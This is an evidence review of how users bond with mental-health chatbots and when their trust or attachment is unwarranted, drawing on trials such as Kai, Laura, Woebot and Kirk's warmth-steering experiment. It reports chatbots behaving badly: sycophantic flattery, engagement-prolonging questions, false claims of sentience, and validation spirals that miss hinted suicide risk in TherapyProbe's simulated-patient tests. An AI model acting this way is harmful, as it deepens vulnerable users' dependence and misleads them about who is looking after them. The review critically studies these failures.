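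These correlations may also have different causes in software. Flückiger and colleagues report that a considerable part of the link in human therapy depends on the therapist. Some therapists form better alliances than others, and their patients do better. Everyone who used CanRelax had the same Lumy, with some personal tailoring, so differences in their ratings must come largely from the users themselves. Users' hopes, moods and habits in answering questionnaires are therefore more likely explanations than they would be in a clinic.

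### The Kai path model

A much larger figure comes from the trial of Kai, the chatbot for distressed Israeli students. Shoshani and colleagues used a path model, in which researchers draw arrows between measures and a program estimates how strong each arrow must be to fit the data. The arrow from alliance to symptoms had a strength of −0.58 (−0.69 to −0.46), which means that students whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger had symptoms 0.58 standard deviations better. The arrow from alliance to engagement had a strength of 0.31 (0.16 to 0.43).

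The researchers, not the program, choose which way the arrows point, and a model with an arrow from improvement to alliance may fit the same data just as well.

Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports alliance results from the group that used Kai, and chance didn't decide which of those students formed a strong alliance. A single trait, such as enthusiasm for self-help, could produce the whole figure if it correlated at 0.76 with both alliance and improvement, because 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.58. Few traits correlate that strongly with both, so it would probably take several causes together to produce the figure. A trait would need to correlate at only 0.42 with each to produce the 0.18 in CanRelax.

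Alliance and improvement can correlate strongly within one group even when the treatment does nothing. If Kai had no effect and half the students would have recovered anyway, those students might well credit Kai and rate the alliance highly, while the others would be disappointed and rate it lower.

The size of the figure is also a reason for caution, since it would be surprising if an alliance with a chatbot mattered twice as much as one with a therapist. Path coefficients aren't the same as simple correlations, and models that correct for measurement error in questionnaires tend to give higher numbers. The students also rated both the alliance and their symptoms themselves.

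Making students use Kai more can't be the only way a strong alliance helps, though it would fit ReachMD's description of the link with symptoms as indirect. Even if engagement translated perfectly into improvement, the indirect link would be 0.31 × 1, or 0.31.

### Alliance and frequency of use

People who report a stronger alliance with general-purpose chatbots also use them more often. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed Belgians who had turned to chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for such support. The correlation between alliance and frequency of use was 0.36 among 73 students and 0.26 among 266 members of the public. Students with a stronger alliance also had longer conversations (0.33), but conversation length was unrelated to alliance among members of the public (0.03).

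People may return because they have formed an alliance, or the alliance may grow because they return. Bernaerts and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about which causes which. They cite a 2024 study by Goldberg and colleagues of a meditation app without human support, which found that alliance and distress were linked in both directions. If that is also true of chatbots, a correlation measured at a single point in time combines the two effects.

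The Belgian survey didn't measure symptoms, and frequent use is a poor substitute for measuring them. Heavier users of Rosie, the chatbot for new parents, were more anxious, and the people who gave Clare the highest early ratings were more likely to have dropped out four weeks later. Schäfer and colleagues found that among those who stayed for four weeks, distress fell slightly but loneliness rose slightly. Without a control group, we can't attribute either change to the alliance, or even to Clare.

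### An exercise adviser with and without friendliness

Researchers tried changing the relationship long before generative chatbots existed. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) describes a month-long experiment from late 2002 with Laura, an animated exercise adviser that talked to people on their home computers for five to ten minutes a day. People mostly answered by choosing from a menu. They were randomly assigned to a friendly Laura, a businesslike Laura, or the same activity charts and educational pages with no adviser.

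Both Lauras asked about exercise, set a goal for the next day and helped with obstacles. The friendly one also made small talk, joked, used first names, sympathised when people were ill, and asked whether it was talking too much. A companion paper by Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, *Establishing the computer-patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, reports that 101 people started and 91 completed the first week. Most of them were students.

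| | No adviser (31 people) | Businesslike Laura (27) | Friendly Laura (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond on day 27 (scale of 1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Task on day 27 | – | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Goal on day 27 | – | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Days with at least 30 minutes' activity, days 22 to 30 | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Days with over 10,000 steps, days 22 to 30 | 2.68 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

People who used the friendly Laura formed a stronger bond with it than people who used the businesslike version, but they didn't agree with it more on tasks or goals, and they exercised no more. They did like it better. At the end, 69% of them chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", compared with 35% of the businesslike group.

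The evidence for a stronger bond is weaker than the published significance test suggests. Bickmore and Picard report a one-sided p-value of about 0.01 for day 27, but comparing their averages and spreads gives about 0.12. The differences are clearer in the farewells and in some individual questions, such as whether Laura and the user respected each other. So the friendliness probably strengthened the bond, though perhaps not by much.

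Bickmore and Picard suggest that the stronger bond may not have led to more exercise because people also needed more negotiation about goals and tasks, because the study was too small, or because a month was too short. The small sample alone could explain the result. The bond rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the 0.278 correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy were entirely causal, that rise would improve the outcome by only about 0.09 standard deviations. With 27 people in one group and 33 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. It therefore can't show that a bond has no effect, but it is evidence against the idea that friendliness alone would transform people's habits.

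The interviews suggest that being asked about exercise may matter more than liking the adviser. Users of both versions said they felt answerable to Laura. One user of the businesslike version felt bad about admitting to no exercise and reconsidered when asked, "are you sure you can't exercise?" The two groups with an adviser also did slightly better than the group without one, though the difference was not quite significant. It was significant among the least active people, but the researchers chose that subgroup only after the study had begun.

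Most people eventually found Laura repetitive, even though its script had over 1,000 different moves, and for several this weakened their motivation.

### A generative and a scripted Woebot

In 2023, Woebot's maker tested whether generated replies strengthen users' bond with the chatbot. It randomly assigned 160 adults to use a generative or a scripted version for two weeks, as reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). Both versions offered the same few exercises, such as challenging negative thoughts and listing things to be grateful for.

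Users confirmed that the generative version had interpreted their problem correctly in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But the average bond score at the end was 3.9 out of 5 in both groups, and satisfaction was also similar. People exchanged fewer messages with the generative version (267 on average, against 342), perhaps because they didn't have to correct it as often.

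So the bond did not visibly improve, even though understanding improved a lot. With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a true difference of about a third of a point in either direction, and it was not designed to detect one. The language model is also several generations old, and its makers restricted it tightly. Users may hardly have noticed the change, since about two-thirds of each group, including the group that had the script, seem to have guessed that they had the generative version.

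We can't tell from this trial whether a stronger alliance improves outcomes, because the bond didn't strengthen and the researchers didn't measure symptoms. They also left out the questions about tasks and goals, which better understanding might have affected more.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the same generative chatbot, with warmth and negotiation each turned on or off. All four versions would provide the same exercises, reminders and safety procedures, and would make clear that the chatbot is an AI.

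| | Chatbot sets the goals and exercises | Chatbot negotiates the goals and exercises |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain tone** | 400 people | 400 people |
| **Warm tone** | 400 people | 400 people |

This design separates the bond from agreement on goals and tasks, which CanRelax couldn't do and Laura's designers didn't try to do. It also uses participants efficiently, because all 1,600 count in both comparisons. The first compares the 800 people with a warm chatbot to the 800 with a plain one, and the second regroups the same people to compare negotiated goals with set ones.

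Participants should have at least moderate depression, so that there is something to improve. They would state their expectations before they start, rate the alliance at weeks 2, 4 and 8, and complete the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every week. The weekly scores would show whether the alliance rose before or after people felt better. At weeks 12 and 26, an interviewer who didn't know which version each person had used would rate their depression, so that the results didn't depend only on participants' own ratings. Other staff would read a sample of transcripts to check that goals changed when people objected. The researchers would also need to follow up people who stopped using the chatbot, since they may be the ones it didn't help.

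The 1,600 figure assumes that each switch raises its part of the alliance by half a standard deviation. That is more than Laura's friendliness achieved, so a pilot study should confirm it first. If the correlation of 0.278 is entirely causal, depression would improve by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on the PHQ-9. Detecting that with 80% probability takes about 800 people on each side of the comparison. Adjusting for starting scores could cut this by perhaps a quarter, but dropout would probably raise it again. If the true link is only 0.15, as in video and telephone therapy, the trial would need about 5,600 people, which is unusually large for a therapy trial. However, more than 36,000 people rated their alliance with Woebot within days of starting to use it.

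Even a clear benefit wouldn't prove that the alliance produced it, because a kind remark might cheer someone up directly. This distinction need not matter to a clinic if its patients recover. If the trial found no difference, its 95% interval would extend about half a point either side of zero, which would rule out the expected difference of 0.7 points. Developers could then reasonably put their effort into better exercises.

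## Recognising unwarranted trust and attachment

Making a chatbot warmer may strengthen a person's bond with it without giving her any better reason to rely on it. Suppose the woman with the broken hip tells her exercise chatbot one evening that she has fallen again and can't put weight on her leg. It replies kindly, and she goes to bed believing that somebody at the clinic will read the message. If nobody does, she was wrong to rely on it, even if she has worked well with it on her exercises.

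*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. A person trusts an AI system when she believes it will keep to a "contract", meaning anything she expects of it, and accepts the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy for that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Her trust is warranted if this capability causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

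A user who believes a program's predictions because it has a polished interface has unwarranted trust, since she would trust them just as much if they got worse. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse at the task, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it is warranted. A user with unwarranted trust may still be lucky, since a program with a polished interface may also predict well.

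In care, a patient's trust is warranted only if the system, or the people behind it, are both able and obliged to do what she expects. A company may be able to keep conversations private and still decide to use them. Jacovi and colleagues remark that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, but their formal definition leaves this out.

### Five things users may wrongly count on

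People may misjudge confidentiality most easily, because typing to a chatbot feels private. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. One said that anyone who logged into their chatbots could see "all of my deepest fears and insecurities". American law doesn't give these conversations the same protection as what patients tell a clinician. Courts can demand them, and the terms of service may let the company use them to train its models.

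Users may also think that a chatbot remembers them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that in effect applies Jacovi's test to this belief. Some people had a chatbot that could read their earlier conversations, and others had one that couldn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated its memory at 83.6 with access and 33.0 without, so their belief mostly matched what the chatbot could do. But among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with friendlier versions rated them 13.2 points more personalised than those with colder ones did. That part of the belief was unwarranted, because a friendly tone doesn't help a chatbot remember.

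| What the user counts on | What would warrant it | What may be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A law or enforceable promise that limits who can read the conversation | The company can read it, use it or hand it over |
| Memory | A record that the chatbot consults in later conversations | A friendly tone gives the impression of one |
| Concern | A reason beyond the chatbot's own words to think that it cares | The chatbot learned its sympathetic wording from people |
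| A duty to act | Someone who receives alerts and has to respond | Nobody knows that the user is in danger |
| Continued existence | A commitment to keep the service going | The company can change or close it at any time |

The conversation alone may not show which column applies. Kai had clinicians on call, so a student had good reason to trust it to alert somebody in a crisis. If she later told a chatbot with nobody on call that she was in crisis, it might answer just as kindly, but nobody would contact her.

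### Telling attachment from dependence

Attachment means feeling close to a chatbot and turning to it for comfort. Like attachment to a therapist, it can help by making it easier to say difficult things and to come back after a bad week. Relying on a chatbot is also fine if it does what the person relies on it for, as a hearing aid does for a deaf person. Dependence becomes a problem when a person feels unable to do without the chatbot even though it no longer helps, or when using it displaces things that would help more.

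| What to ask about | Attachment that helps | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| After a conversation | She tries what they agreed, or feels calmer and stops | She asks the same question again, or feels worse and carries on |
| When it is unavailable | She is disappointed and does something else | She is distressed and can't settle |
| Other people | She tells her sister as much as before, or more | She tells the chatbot what she used to tell her sister |
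| Enjoyment | She goes back because it is still useful | She wants it more while liking it less |
| Whose needs come first | Hers | She feels she has to look after the chatbot |

The last sign is that users feel they must attend to the AI's needs and emotions. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022), an analysis of 582 posts about the companion chatbot Replika, found that some users felt this way. This sets their dependence apart from dependence on other technology, such as phones, which people rarely think of as having needs.

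These signs come from different studies and are not a clinical test, and some are ambiguous. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". That sadness may be a reaction to being alone, in which case taking the chatbot away would make things worse.

The table deliberately omits time spent. Someone who writes for two hours a week during a divorce may be working hard on her problems, while another person who writes for twenty minutes may be asking for the same reassurance every night.

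### What makes people attached

People readily attribute a mind to anything that writes fluently, sometimes even when they know better. One man in Vecchione's study had a romantic relationship with a persona he had built. He described it as a robot that didn't care, yet said his heart beat faster when he talked to "her". Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 frequent users through diaries, chats and interviews, and concluded that warm, personalised language seemed to discourage them from remembering they were talking to a machine.

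Constant availability is another cause. All 24 of these users mentioned convenience, and one liked that the chatbot was "there whenever I'm in trouble". A chatbot also can't get tired of anyone, which mattered to people who feared being a burden on their friends. But weekly therapy leaves six days between sessions when a patient has to try things for herself. If a chatbot soothes every worry as it arises, she never finds out that some worries pass on their own. Vecchione and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that chatbots may strengthen reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and some sessions in their own diaries lasted four hours.

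The evidence on memory and personalisation is mixed. Volpato and colleagues think personalisation makes a chatbot feel familiar, and that familiarity builds trust. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points on a 100-point scale) but had little effect on most other measures. Their study is better evidence about cause, at least over a month, because they assigned memory at random. Memory may matter more after a year, when leaving would mean explaining one's life again to a new chatbot.

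Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or doesn't benefit them. Vecchione's participants called it "glazing", and several had told their chatbots to stop. One wished the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more". By Jacovi's definition, trust that comes from constant agreement is unwarranted, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone will gain users' trust whether those users are right or wrong. Vecchione and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sycophantic conversations left people with more extreme attitudes and greater overconfidence for at least a week. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained of excessive validation.

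Developers may produce such behaviour without intending to, because they often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. In Kirk's experiment, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation but only 4 points more after the twentieth, and never found these versions more helpful. A developer who relied on the first ratings would greatly overestimate how much people would enjoy the friendliness a month later.

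The last mechanism is payment by engagement, where a company earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer or more often. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* warns that chatbots often prioritise keeping users over therapeutic rigour. One of Vecchione's participants noticed that every chat ended with questions, as if to keep it going. Another found that the chatbot "still has the last word" even after being ordered to stop asking.

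These complaints show how the chatbots behaved but not why. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing. It does earn more if attached customers keep renewing, so it still has an incentive to encourage attachment, though a less direct one than a website that sells advertising by the minute.

### Two four-week experiments

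In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Seven of the researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four at OpenAI. The experiment is apparently the same one in which Shi and colleagues found a growing preference for AI, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

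In Fang and colleagues' study, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is the study's best-known result and also its weakest, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may have talked to it longer. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

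On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't attribute either change to ChatGPT. Most participants were far from emotionally dependent, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

People randomly assigned to use either voice were less dependent than those assigned to type, even though a human-sounding voice might seem likelier to create a strong attachment. But this comparison adjusts for time spent, and the voices led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 by text). Since longer use went with more dependence, the voices' advantage would probably shrink without the adjustment.

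In one study, people who trusted ChatGPT more at the end were also more dependent on it. That fits the idea that unwarranted trust leads to dependence, but the study measured trust and dependence at the same time and didn't assess whether the trust was warranted.

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern while the model wrote, they created five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

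| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was (0 to 100) | 7.4 higher |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | 0.2 higher, not significant |
| Feeling understood (0 to 100) | 10.3 higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | 6.0 higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | 5.8 higher |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (−0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |
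| Social health after a month | 0.04 standard deviations better, not significant |

This is the best evidence that a designer can create attachment on purpose. It is also good evidence that the attachment didn't help the average user within a month, since the interval for emotional health excludes even a small benefit. People felt slightly happier straight after talking to a warmer version, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Similarly, in the experiment on Laura, the exercise adviser, friendliness strengthened the bond but not the exercise habit.

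People grew most attached to a moderately warm version. The warmest version, which might claim experiences that software can't have, put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than the moderately warm version, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

They also report that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they interpret as a sign of dependency. This figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and random drift alone would have put about a quarter of people in each group. They also measured "wanting" only by how sad people felt when conversations ended.

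The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when they also talked about emotional matters rather than politics. The first result only just passed a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test, but the second was much clearer.

The two experiments' results on personal conversations seem to conflict, possibly because they measured different things. In Kirk's, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 8.6 points, and ended with very slightly worse emotional health. In Fang's, people given personal topics were less dependent than people who chose their own. Kirk's measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, which can be sensible, while Fang's measure of dependence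 covered needing the chatbot and being upset without it. A person could easily score high on the first and low on the second.

### Lonely students and Kai

The trial of Kai is the best evidence that lonely people can benefit from a chatbot. Shoshani and colleagues measured students' loneliness before randomly assigning them to Kai or a comparison group. Among the lonelier students, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points more than waiting did, compared with 1.1 points among the less lonely. For depression, the figures were 2.1 and 1.2. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a finding that lonely users improved, though something else the lonelier students had in common might explain their larger benefit.

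Kai also helped more with anxiety among students whose attachment style, or lasting pattern of behaviour in close relationships, was insecure. Students with an anxious style fear rejection and want reassurance, and those with an avoidant style keep others at a distance. The benefit was 2.6 points for students with high attachment anxiety and 1.6 for those with low attachment anxiety. The difference was smaller for avoidance (2.4 points for high and 2.0 for low). Perhaps avoidant students accepted a chatbot that asks about their feelings because they liked being able to stop whenever they wanted.

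The 51 loneliest students also used Kai about twice as much as the 71 least lonely, writing an average of 2,490 words a week compared with 1,217. Shoshani and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether greater use explained the greater benefit. In the model, students with more loneliness, less support and less secure attachment used Kai more (0.41), and students who used it more had a larger fall in anxiety (0.44). The product of the two, 0.18, accounts for most of the total link of 0.22.

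That is weaker evidence than the comparison with the waiting list. The researchers thought of the analysis after the trial and had not assigned any students to write more. Students who were feeling better may have written more because they believed Kai was working.

Heavier use was associated with less anxiety in the Kai trial, but with more loneliness and dependence in Fang's. The chatbots may have had different effects, since Kai offered structured exercises and encouraged students to think about the people in their lives, while Fang's participants used ordinary ChatGPT. The results may also differ because different kinds of people chose to use each chatbot heavily. Until a trial randomly assigns the amount of use, clinics shouldn't treat heavy use as a sign of success or harm.

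The Kai trial doesn't show whether lonely people who like a chatbot lose interest in human help, which is a common worry. Shoshani and colleagues report that 75.7% of Kai's users wanted to continue with it, while 58.4% of students in group therapy wanted more sessions. But these answers come from different students, and someone who wants more of Kai may be just as willing to see a therapist as before. The published results also include no measure of dependence on Kai, so some of the lonely students who became less anxious may also have become dependent on it.

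### What users write about closeness

*Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close*, a University of Sussex press article (Welstead, 2025), reports on an analysis by researchers there of feedback from 4,000 Wysa users. The researchers describe a loop in which users confide something personal, feel grateful and safe from judgement, and gain confidence or energy, which leads them to confide more. Over time some users came to call Wysa a friend, a therapist or occasionally a partner.

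This evidence doesn't fully support the headline. People may describe an app more affectionately because they felt helped, and those who felt nothing may not write feedback. The feedback also can't show that Wysa worked better for users who felt close to it, since there was no measure of their symptoms. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, warned that the same loop could leave dangerous ideas unchallenged, particularly in standard chatbots not designed for mental health.

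Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, came to a less favourable view of closeness. They analysed 5,126 posts about AI and mental health from 47 Reddit communities, using language models to label each post for Bordin's three parts of the alliance and for the writer's overall opinion of the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, a favourable opinion was strongly associated with agreement on tasks (0.93) and goals (0.79), but only weakly with a strong bond (0.12).

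The 0.93 is partly a result of the method. If someone writes that a chatbot helped her keep a journal, a labeller will probably mark both the task and the opinion as positive, so one sentence produces two scores that agree. The low figure for the bond is more interesting, because it means many people described feeling close to the AI and still thought badly of it. These posts often mentioned addiction or emotional dependence, especially when people used the AI for company.

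The pattern comes from posts that were already negative, so it doesn't show that strong bonds usually lead to dependence. But it does show why a clinic can't take reassurance from a high bond score alone.

### When the chatbot changes or disappears

When Woebot closed in 2025, a user who had learned from it how to challenge gloomy thoughts could keep doing so in a notebook, but a user who relied on its daily check-ins lost the part that helped her.

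Users of companion chatbots can be much more distressed when the service closes. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes Mike, who had created a companion called Anne in the app Soulmate. When the app closed in 2023, he said, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." In a study of 58 Soulmate users around the time of the shutdown, most described the loss as something like a death, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

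In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with a chatbot. Eleven were withdrawals, and the rest included new models, limits on messages and restrictions on romantic talk. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users who regarded it as a friend protested. The man in Vecchione's study said the changes had "lobotomized" the persona he loved. He tried to move her to another service but got only "a xerox of a Xerox".

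Do and colleagues then examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities about these chatbots, covering 19 of the cases. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change. The increases tended to be larger when the change ended more of the relationship, or when the company gave users little help with the transition. The researchers also followed unrelated communities, such as one about films, to account for changes in general mood.

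The results probably exaggerate how upset the average user was. When a company closes a chatbot, distressed users have more reason to post than contented ones, so the posts can become more distressed even if few users are. The study also included most of the milder changes only if users had already complained publicly. It followed each community for just two weeks afterwards, so it can't show how long the distress lasted.

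Half of the 30 changes had a safety or regulatory reason. Character.AI, for example, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide had brought legal and regulatory pressure, and some of them were very distressed to lose access. A company may therefore have to choose between leaving a harmful feature in place and hurting people who have become attached to it. The choice would be easier if fewer people depended on the chatbot.

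### How little is known about frequency

There are now many reports of harm, some very serious, and families have sued after the deaths of young users. Vecchione and colleagues cite research on conversations in which users' delusions or emotional dependence grew. It found that chatbots wrongly presented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. One of their own participants said a chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", until a conversation with a human therapist settled the matter.

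None of this shows how often harm happens. Lawsuits and case studies begin with people who were harmed. In the Reddit study, 51% of posts mentioned a risk or limitation, most commonly addiction and dependence. But that is a share of posts rather than users, and people with a problem have more reason to post. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to follow a representative group of users, count how many became dependent, and compare them with similar people who had no chatbot.

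Even a low rate of serious harm could affect many people. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants before the experiment, 33% said they had turned to AI for company or comfort in the past year, and 4% did so every day. The experiment's results were reassuring about average harm over a month, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in a thousand, only about two of the 2,028 participants would be affected, and nobody could tell them apart from people who would have had a crisis anyway.

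### The case for letting people choose

Lonely people would lose the most from a rule against such bonds. Besides the Kai results, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a study where daily texting with a human peer worked better than texting with an AI. But the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and the chatbot may have had no memory, so the comparison somewhat favoured the human peers.

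Many people who turn to a chatbot have no friend or therapist to turn to instead. One of Vecchione's participants couldn't afford $200 for a therapy session, or even a reduced rate. Another said she wished she had somebody to talk to. Vecchione and colleagues call this a constrained choice, meaning that people accept the risks because they have nothing better. That is a strong argument for offering more care, but it does little to justify taking the chatbot away, which would leave these people with less than they have now.

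Defenders can also say that adults are entitled to form attachments that others find odd. People may spend their evenings with a parrot or write to a pen friend they'll never meet, and nobody asks them to prove that it's good for them. The best reply is that no company has shaped the parrot owner's wishes. In Kirk's experiment, a month with a warmer chatbot made people want more AI companionship in future, so a company that cites its customers' wishes may be citing wishes it helped create. Human friendships also make people want more friendship, and we don't normally count that against them. But friendship usually does people good, whereas the warmer chatbots brought no measurable benefit after a month.

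Time with other people may matter more to a person's well-being than the bond with an AI itself. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human contact. If that link is causal, the same bond could harm a woman who has stopped ringing her friends but not one who sees them every week.

An adult's choice can justify an attachment, but not a false belief that led to the choice. If the 88-year-old man has stopped wearing his alarm because he thinks the voice on the telephone is looking after him, his family should worry, however much he enjoys the calls.

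## Designing against unwarranted trust and attachment

The service could help the man who has stopped wearing his alarm either by having the AI tell him that nobody is listening to his calls or by paying somebody to listen. Both options would make his trust match what the service does. Companies tend to choose the warning because it costs less than employing a nurse.

### What the chatbot says about itself

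A clinic can tell patients once, at every session, or every few hours that they are talking to software. The label experiments suggest that this honesty does little harm. Timed reminders also do little harm, but they rarely appear. Students who used Kai spent less than three hours a week on it, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would hardly ever have reached them.

Saying "I am an AI" also leaves out most of what a patient needs to know. The woman who fell again needed to know whether anyone at the clinic would read her message. When she reports the fall, the chatbot should tell her that nobody will see the message before nine, and that she should ring for an ambulance if she can't put weight on the leg. This is worth saying even though it may feel abrupt to a frightened person. To find out whether the explanation works for patients, the clinic can ask them who would read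 a message sent tonight and when, since wrong answers directly reveal unwarranted trust.

Designers must also decide whether the chatbot may claim to have feelings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience. It also forbids them to escalate emotional closeness on their own initiative. If a user feels a little lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say that talking to the user makes it happy. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI staff, likewise describes the goal of making a model warm without giving it an invented backstory or a fear of death.

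Even OpenAI has trouble following its own guidance on attachment. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example of a good reply to someone who prefers talking to AIs over real people. Most of the reply is sensible, and it ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. But it opens with "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" and later promises to be there anytime. These are odd things to say to someone who may already be too attached. A clinic can cut such lines and lose little, since people tend to discount them once they know an AI wrote them.

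A chatbot's memory can be absent, hidden or visible to the patient. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec has a new section on using memories and earlier conversations, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes as advice to work the details in silently or naturally where possible. That suits restaurant recommendations, but in care it is better for the chatbot to mention, for example, that a patient said on Monday that the stairs hurt, and to ask if they still do, because then she can correct it. She should also have a page where she can read and delete what the system keeps, though some patients will dislike seeing their worst evenings listed. The design has failed if patients talk as though the chatbot knew things that aren't in the record.

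### Putting the effort into the work

The results from CanRelax and Laura give designers some reason to favour tasks and goals over friendliness. Warmth can also do harm. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warm made them much more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend it on improving how the chatbot sets, explains and changes exercises.

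A clinic's chatbot may need to override the underlying model's defaults. In conversations about mental health, the 2025 Model Spec tells models to help the user feel heard rather than focus on "fixing" the problem, and to avoid recommending specific treatments. That is reasonable for a stranger using ChatGPT, but not for a clinic whose staff have chosen the exercises. OpenAI allows developers to change this rule.

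The opposite danger is that a chatbot offers solutions too quickly, as the experts who rated chatbots' repairs complained. Xu and colleagues recommend combining emotional support with relevant guidance. Two signs that the balance is wrong are a bond score well above the task score and a set of goals that no patient ever changes.

A chatbot that puts the work first will sometimes have to disagree. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) show what can happen if it doesn't. They used a language model to simulate patients with conditions such as depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts in conversations with three open-source mental health chatbots. The chatbots offered suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time when prompts mentioned suicide directly, but all three sometimes missed it when patients only hinted at it over several turns.

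The most common of the 67 failures the team found was a spiral of validation, which occurred 19 times. A patient says that nothing seems to matter, and the chatbot answers that this sounds really difficult. The patient confides something darker and gets a similar answer. After a dozen turns, the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot replies that the exhaustion "is valid". Each reply looks acceptable on its own, so a test that evaluates replies one at a time would pass them all.

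The 67 failures don't show how often real conversations go wrong, because a search program steered the simulated patients towards trouble. Those patients could escalate their distress as one of their moves, so validation may not have caused their growing hopelessness. The chatbots were also small models. But three practitioners who read the transcripts without labels all found the spirals concerning, which is reason enough to test for them.

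Chandra and colleagues suggest counting validating replies and, after a certain number in a row, requiring a coping suggestion or a new way of seeing the problem. They don't specify the number. Three seems a fair start, though any fixed number will be wrong for some people, such as someone whose mother has just died.

The timing of a disagreement also matters. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl point out that in human therapy an existing bond helps to contain the tension it causes. A chatbot could question something small, such as the time of day for an exercise, before it questions a patient's view of her marriage. Developers can also train models to flatter less. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance.

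Patients may also feel judged and leave if the chatbot disagrees too much. The October 2026 Model Spec has models raise overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the user, which is about right for most choices in care. Staff can test the chatbot every month by posing as patients, proposing bad plans, and counting how many it questions.

### Ending a conversation and handing it over

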